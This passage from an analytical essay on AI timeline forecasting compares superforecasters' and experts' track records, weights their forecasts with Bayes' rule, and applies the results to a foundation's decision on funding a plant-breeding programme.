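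Tetlock and colleagues also found that accuracy fell faster as forecasts reached further ahead on the subject where specialists had no lead over non-specialists at short range. This is some reason to trust AI experts' long-range forecasts, because they do have a short-range lead, but the comparison covers only two subjects.

*Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes* notes that both subjects also changed slowly. Tetlock and colleagues chose questions on which between 5% and 25% of cases would change over 25 years, to give forecasters a fair chance. They admit anyone could see that Pakistan was more likely than Ireland to build a nuclear bomb. AI has changed far more in four years than most borders do in 25.

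A high AUC also doesn't show that a forecaster's probabilities were right. Someone who gave 20% to every country that later tested a bomb and 10% to every other country would score a perfect 1, even though their 20% forecasts came true every time. A planner needs to know whether the chance of late AI is 20% or 60%, and skill at ranking countries doesn't help with that.

Tetlock and colleagues also acknowledge that few people took part, that participants had little time to think, and that the probability scale was flawed. The researchers counted people as experts if they had postgraduate training in a relevant discipline and saw the topic as central to their profession. The experts' lead depends on how one treats near misses. It grows if one scores the forecasts as though Iran had acquired nuclear weapons before 2022, and disappears if one scores them as though there had been a nuclear war.

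Long forecasts can go wrong in another way, even when the short ones are good. If an event has the same chance f of happening every year, and the years are independent, then:

chance of it happening within T years = 1 − (1 − f)ᵀ

An event with a 1% chance of happening each year has a 63% chance of happening at least once in a century. Some people add the yearly chances and get 100%, while others give an answer close to 1%. Tetlock and colleagues cite earlier research that found people usually underestimate how fast risk accumulates.

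The XPT's forecasters don't seem to have made this mistake about AGI. Superforecasters gave it a 1% chance by 2030, about eight years away. If the yearly chance stayed the same, that would become about 3.5% by 2050, but they said 20.5%. Domain experts gave 9% by 2030, which would become 28%, but they said 46%. Both groups therefore expected the yearly chance of AGI to rise, the superforecasters much more steeply. Most of the superforecasters' 20.5% comes from what they thought would happen after 2030, so we can learn little from the 2020s about whether they were right.

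### The case for the superforecasters

People who favor superforecasters can cite the forecasters' accuracy across many subjects, their smaller personal stake in AI, and their readiness to change their minds.

Accuracy across subjects includes good calibration, which means that events forecast as 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. In October 2026 a team led by the psychologist Michael Gilead of Tel Aviv University published a test of calibration in the journal *PNAS*, using about a million forecasts from the prediction markets Polymarket, Kalshi and Manifold, and from Metaculus. According to the abstract, quoted in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (Tabarrok 2026), events with a forecast probability of p% happened about p% of the time.

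The platforms' forecasts covered ten years and 12 subject areas, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026). They were already well calibrated a quarter of the way through the time a question was open. After that they became more accurate mainly because forecasters got better at telling which events would happen. But the platforms overestimated the chances of events involving technology, war and international relations, and underestimated those involving elections.

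The study supports pooling many people's judgments, but most people on these platforms aren't superforecasters, and a planner can pool experts' forecasts just as easily. In the XPT, superforecasters were about as accurate overall as experts. The questions in Gilead's study ran for hours to years, so it doesn't test anyone's forecasts for 2050. *The knowability of the future*, which seems to be an earlier version of the paper, concluded that the future may be knowable earlier and more broadly than people often assume. The published abstract makes only the weaker claim that large numbers of forecasts, taken together, provide informative estimates.

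The finding about technology suggests that people expect too much from new technologies in general, but they could still underestimate AI, so it doesn't necessarily support late dates. A general tendency can hide an opposite error on one subject, just as good calibration overall can. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% probability to each of 100 events, 50 about technology and 50 about elections. If 5 of the technology events and 15 of the election events happen, the forecaster is perfectly calibrated overall, but the forecasts were too high for technology and too low for elections.

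AI does seem to be an exception. Alexander writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and it appears to have solved one in September. Some experts don't think these misses show a flaw in the forecasters' methods, but planners still shouldn't assume that calibration on elections and wars carries over to AI.

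The argument about personal stake is that AI experts gain attention and funding if people believe powerful AI is close. Tetlock and colleagues raised the same concern about specialists in world politics. They expected experts on nuclear proliferation to overestimate its risk, because that risk makes their knowledge important. But they added that sensible experts know too many false alarms would damage their credibility.

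AI experts' short-term forecasts have mostly been too slow, whereas a self-interested bias towards early dates would probably have made them too fast. Todd found that even the leaders of AI companies were only a little too optimistic. Experts could still exaggerate how soon AGI will arrive, since nobody can check that for years, while being careful about next year's benchmarks. But the XPT's experts on other risks had little to gain from early AI, and they expected advanced AI about as soon as the AI specialists did. Superforecasters are not completely disinterested either, because they also have reputations to protect.

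### What does a change of mind show?

Since 2022, superforecasters have raised their probability of AGI by 2050 from 20.5% to about 44%, while AI experts have changed theirs little. Whether this counts in the superforecasters' favor depends on how a sensible forecaster's probability should change over time.

A consistent forecaster's estimate today equals the average of the estimates they might hold later, so they can't expect to change their mind in a particular direction.

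Suppose Leo gives an 80% chance that AGI will not arrive by 2050. He thinks there is a 25% chance of a breakthrough in the next four years, which would lower his figure to 56%. Without one, he must raise his figure to 88%, because 0.25 × 56% + 0.75 × 88% = 80%. If he were sure his figure would be 56% in four years, he should say 56% now.

The condition applies to averages, so forecasts can still move in the same direction several times in a row. Leo expects his probability of late AI to rise slightly in most four-year periods and fall sharply in a few. If the chance of a rise stays at 75% from one period to the next, he will see three rises in a row 42% of the time (0.75³), even if he makes no mistakes.

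A single large move isn't proof of a mistake either. Write q for the chance that a consistent forecaster who starts at 20.5% ever reaches 44%. If they get there, they will expect to stay at 44% on average, and if they don't, their forecast can't fall below zero. Today's forecast must therefore be at least q × 44%, so q can be at most 20.5 / 44, or 47%. The superforecasters' move is about as surprising as a coin landing heads. (This treats the group's median as one person's forecast, and ignores the change in the definition of AGI.)

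Repeated revisions to forecasts are stronger evidence of error when they happen on many separate questions and an onlooker could have predicted the next one. Forecasters have had to revise their predictions about AI benchmarks, company revenue and mathematics towards faster progress, which suggests that they were biased. But the same few advances in AI caused many of these revisions, so they are weaker evidence than their number suggests.

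Forecasters can also overcorrect. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that some people predicted scores of around 90% on SWE-bench Verified because benchmark scores tend to rise quickly once they start to climb, but those forecasts proved too high.

The size of an update doesn't show how well a forecaster handles evidence. The superforecasters' odds of AGI by 2050 tripled, from 0.26 to 0.79, but they had more reason than the experts to change their minds, because they had given lower probabilities to what then happened in AI. People whose earlier forecasts had been better would have moved less. Superforecasters deserve credit for responding to the evidence, but their record should also include the errors that made the response necessary.

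LEAP's members gave their AGI dates in spring 2026, before the evidence that led other forecasters to expect AI much sooner. If a planner trusts the experts and thinks their probability of late AI is equally likely to be 60% or 50% the next time FRI asks, the consistency condition implies that the planner should now use 55%, not the published 60%.

### Weighting the groups by their results

Bayes' rule provides a way to turn the XPT's results into weights. It says:

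new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio here is the probability that experts gave to what happened, divided by the probability that superforecasters gave to it. If the Forecasting Research Institute's results for MATH, MMLU, QuALITY and the Mathematical Olympiad were independent, a planner could multiply their four ratios:

2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 = about 65

A planner who began by trusting the groups equally would then favor the experts by 65 to 1, giving them more than 98% of the weight. But the results are not independent, because the same improvements in training helped with all of them.

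At the other extreme, the four results amount to one surprise about language models, measured four times. The planner should then use a typical ratio instead of the product. The fourth root of 65 is about 2.8, and odds of 2.8 to 1 give the experts 74% of the weight and the superforecasters 26%. In 2022, domain experts had a late tail of 54% after 2050 and superforecasters had one of 79.5%, so the combined figure is:

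0.74 × 54% + 0.26 × 79.5% = about 61%

The table shows how the answer changes with the number of separate surprises.

| How the planner treats the four results | Odds for experts | Experts' weight | Late tail after 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant to dates as far off as 2050 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 67% |
| One surprise | 2.8 to 1 | 74% | 61% |
| Two independent surprises | 8 to 1 | 89% | 57% |
| Four independent surprises | 65 to 1 | 98% | 54% |

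Counting one surprise seems more accurate than counting four. Even 2.8 may be too high, because the published percentages are probably each group's chance of a result at least as good as the actual one. Bayes' rule needs the chance of that particular result. For example, if both groups' forecasts for MMLU were bell curves of the same width, the correct ratio would be 2.3 instead of 3.5.

The calculation also assumes that whatever made the experts better at forecasting benchmarks makes them better at forecasting AGI. Someone could have predicted the rise in MATH scores and still be wrong about how far AI is from replacing a scientist. A planner who thinks the two skills are only weakly related should choose a figure between 61% and 67%.

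But none of these numbers is suitable for planning today, because forecasters gave them before ChatGPT was released. The calculation uses later events only to choose between the groups. It doesn't update either group's October 2022 forecast, although the same events should have changed what both groups believed about 2050.

Applying the same weights to LEAP's 2026 figures gives 59%. This is close to 61% only by coincidence, since progress in AI has lowered the probability of late AI while FRI's stricter definition of AGI has raised it. LEAP's experts also may not deserve the extra weight, because FRI recruited a broader group than it did for the XPT. However, any choice of weights now gives an answer between 56% and 60%.

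### What hangs on the choice?

Suppose a foundation can spend $40 million now to train plant breeders, whose new crops would reach farmers around 2050. If transformative AI has not arrived by then, the crops will be worth $100 million. If it has, AI will already have produced better ones, and the programme will be worth nothing. The foundation's expected gain is:

late tail × $100 million − $40 million

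A planner should go ahead if they put the probability of late AI above 40%. The table uses AGI as a stand-in for transformative AI. Its last row shows an invented forecaster, Mia, who gives AI a 60% chance of arriving before 2030, 30% between 2030 and 2050, and 10% later or never.

| Whose forecast | Late tail after 2050 | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | 79.5% | $39.5 million |
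| XPT domain experts, 2022 | 54% | $14 million |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | 60% | $20 million |
| LEAP superforecasters, 2026 | 56% | $16 million |
| Mia, who expects AI before 2030 | 10% | −$30 million |

In 2022, using one group's probability instead of the other's would have changed the expected gain by $25.5 million. In 2026 it changes the gain by only $4 million, and it would affect the decision only if the programme cost between $56 million and $60 million. Replacing either LEAP group's probability with Mia's changes the gain by at least $46 million and turns the programme from a good investment into a bad one.

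Mia's 10% is an assumption, and other people who expect AI early may give late dates a higher probability. Someone who thinks that AI will either arrive before 2030 or stall for a long time might give 30% to dates after 2050. The programme would still lose money on that forecast. To justify the programme, a person whose median is before 2030 would have to give more than 40% to dates after 2050 and less than 10% to the two decades in between, which few people are likely to believe.

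The foundation doesn't have to accept Mia's forecast completely to turn the programme down. If it gives her a weight of w and gives the rest to LEAP, whose two groups average 58%, it breaks even when:

w × 10% + (1 − w) × 58% = 40%

This gives w = 37.5%. A foundation that puts more weight than that on forecasters like Mia should keep its money.

The right weight is unclear. Forecasts of fast progress have recently been closer to the truth than LEAP's, and in November 2026 several groups moved their forecasts to much earlier dates. But much of the new evidence came from a single company, and the forecasters who expect fast progress have no record over decades either. A weight of a third or a half seems easier to defend than a weight near 0 or 1.

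AI forecasting systems can't settle this question yet. Alexander writes that they cost far less than a team of superforecasters but did significantly worse on conditional questions when FRI tested them about a year earlier. These are questions about how likely one thing is if another happens, and planners often need to answer them. For example, they may need to estimate how many farmers would use the new crops if AI arrived late.

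### Which event would make the programme useless?

The definition of transformative AI can matter more than the choice of forecaster. In the follow-up to the XPT, superforecasters gave a 3.8% chance, and experts a 16% chance, that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year by 2070. The chance that such growth will not have happened by 2050 is therefore at least 96% for superforecasters and 84% for experts. If the new crops would become worthless only after an economic change that large, the programme's expected gain is at least $56 million on the superforecasters' figures and $44 million on the experts'.

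The foundation should ask forecasters when AI-designed crops will be in general use, because that would make its plant-breeding programme useless. Neither AGI nor 15% growth is quite the right event for this purpose. AI could learn to design better crops long before it can do every office job, and economic growth could still be slow at that point. But general use would take longer, because somebody still has to grow the new plants for several seasons, test them and persuade farmers to buy them.

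For some plans, the event that matters is one on which the groups disagree widely. A programme to train judges or diplomats, for example, might remain useful as long as people are in charge. The two sides of the 2023 adversarial collaboration gave median dates of 2045 and 2450 for AI displacing humans, so the programme's value would depend heavily on which side was right.

### When to hedge

A planner doesn't need to pick a group if every plausible forecast leads to the same decision. Even Mia would support the plant-breeding programme at $5 million, and neither LEAP group would support it at $90 million. Hedging is worth considering when plausible forecasts fall on both sides of the break-even point and the planner has no good way to choose between them.

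A foundation can hedge by dividing its money between projects that help only if AI arrives late and projects that help only if it arrives early. If the two kinds are equally valuable, and each doubling of either budget does the same amount of extra good, the best division matches the probabilities. A planner who gives late AI a 58% probability would put 58% of the money into projects for late AI, and one who gives it 34% would put in 34%. A small error in the forecast then shifts a little money instead of reversing the whole decision. If the second $10 million does as much good as the first, however, a planner who only wants the highest expected gain should put everything into the better option.

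The foundation could also spend in stages. Suppose it trusts Mia and LEAP equally, which gives it a 34% probability that transformative AI arrives late. Paying the full $40 million now would lose $6 million on average. But it might be able to pay $8 million now for a small programme and decide in 2030 whether to spend another $35 million. If it pays for both stages, the total is $3 million higher because splitting the work is less efficient.

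If transformative AI arrives before 2030, the foundation stops and loses only the $8 million. Mia thinks there is a 40% chance that it won't arrive by then. LEAP's members would probably say something like 95%, so the foundation's own figure is 67.5%. If AI hasn't arrived, the late tail rises from 34% to about 50% (34 divided by 67.5), which is high enough to justify the remaining $35 million. The expected gain in millions of dollars is:

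34 − 0.675 × 35 − 8 = about 2.4

For the undecided foundation, spending in stages therefore turns an expected loss of $6 million into an expected gain of $2.4 million, which is also better than doing nothing. A foundation that trusted only LEAP would do slightly better by paying everything at once, with an expected gain of $18 million instead of $16.75 million. If the small programme cost more than about $10.4 million, the undecided foundation would do better to spend nothing until 2030.
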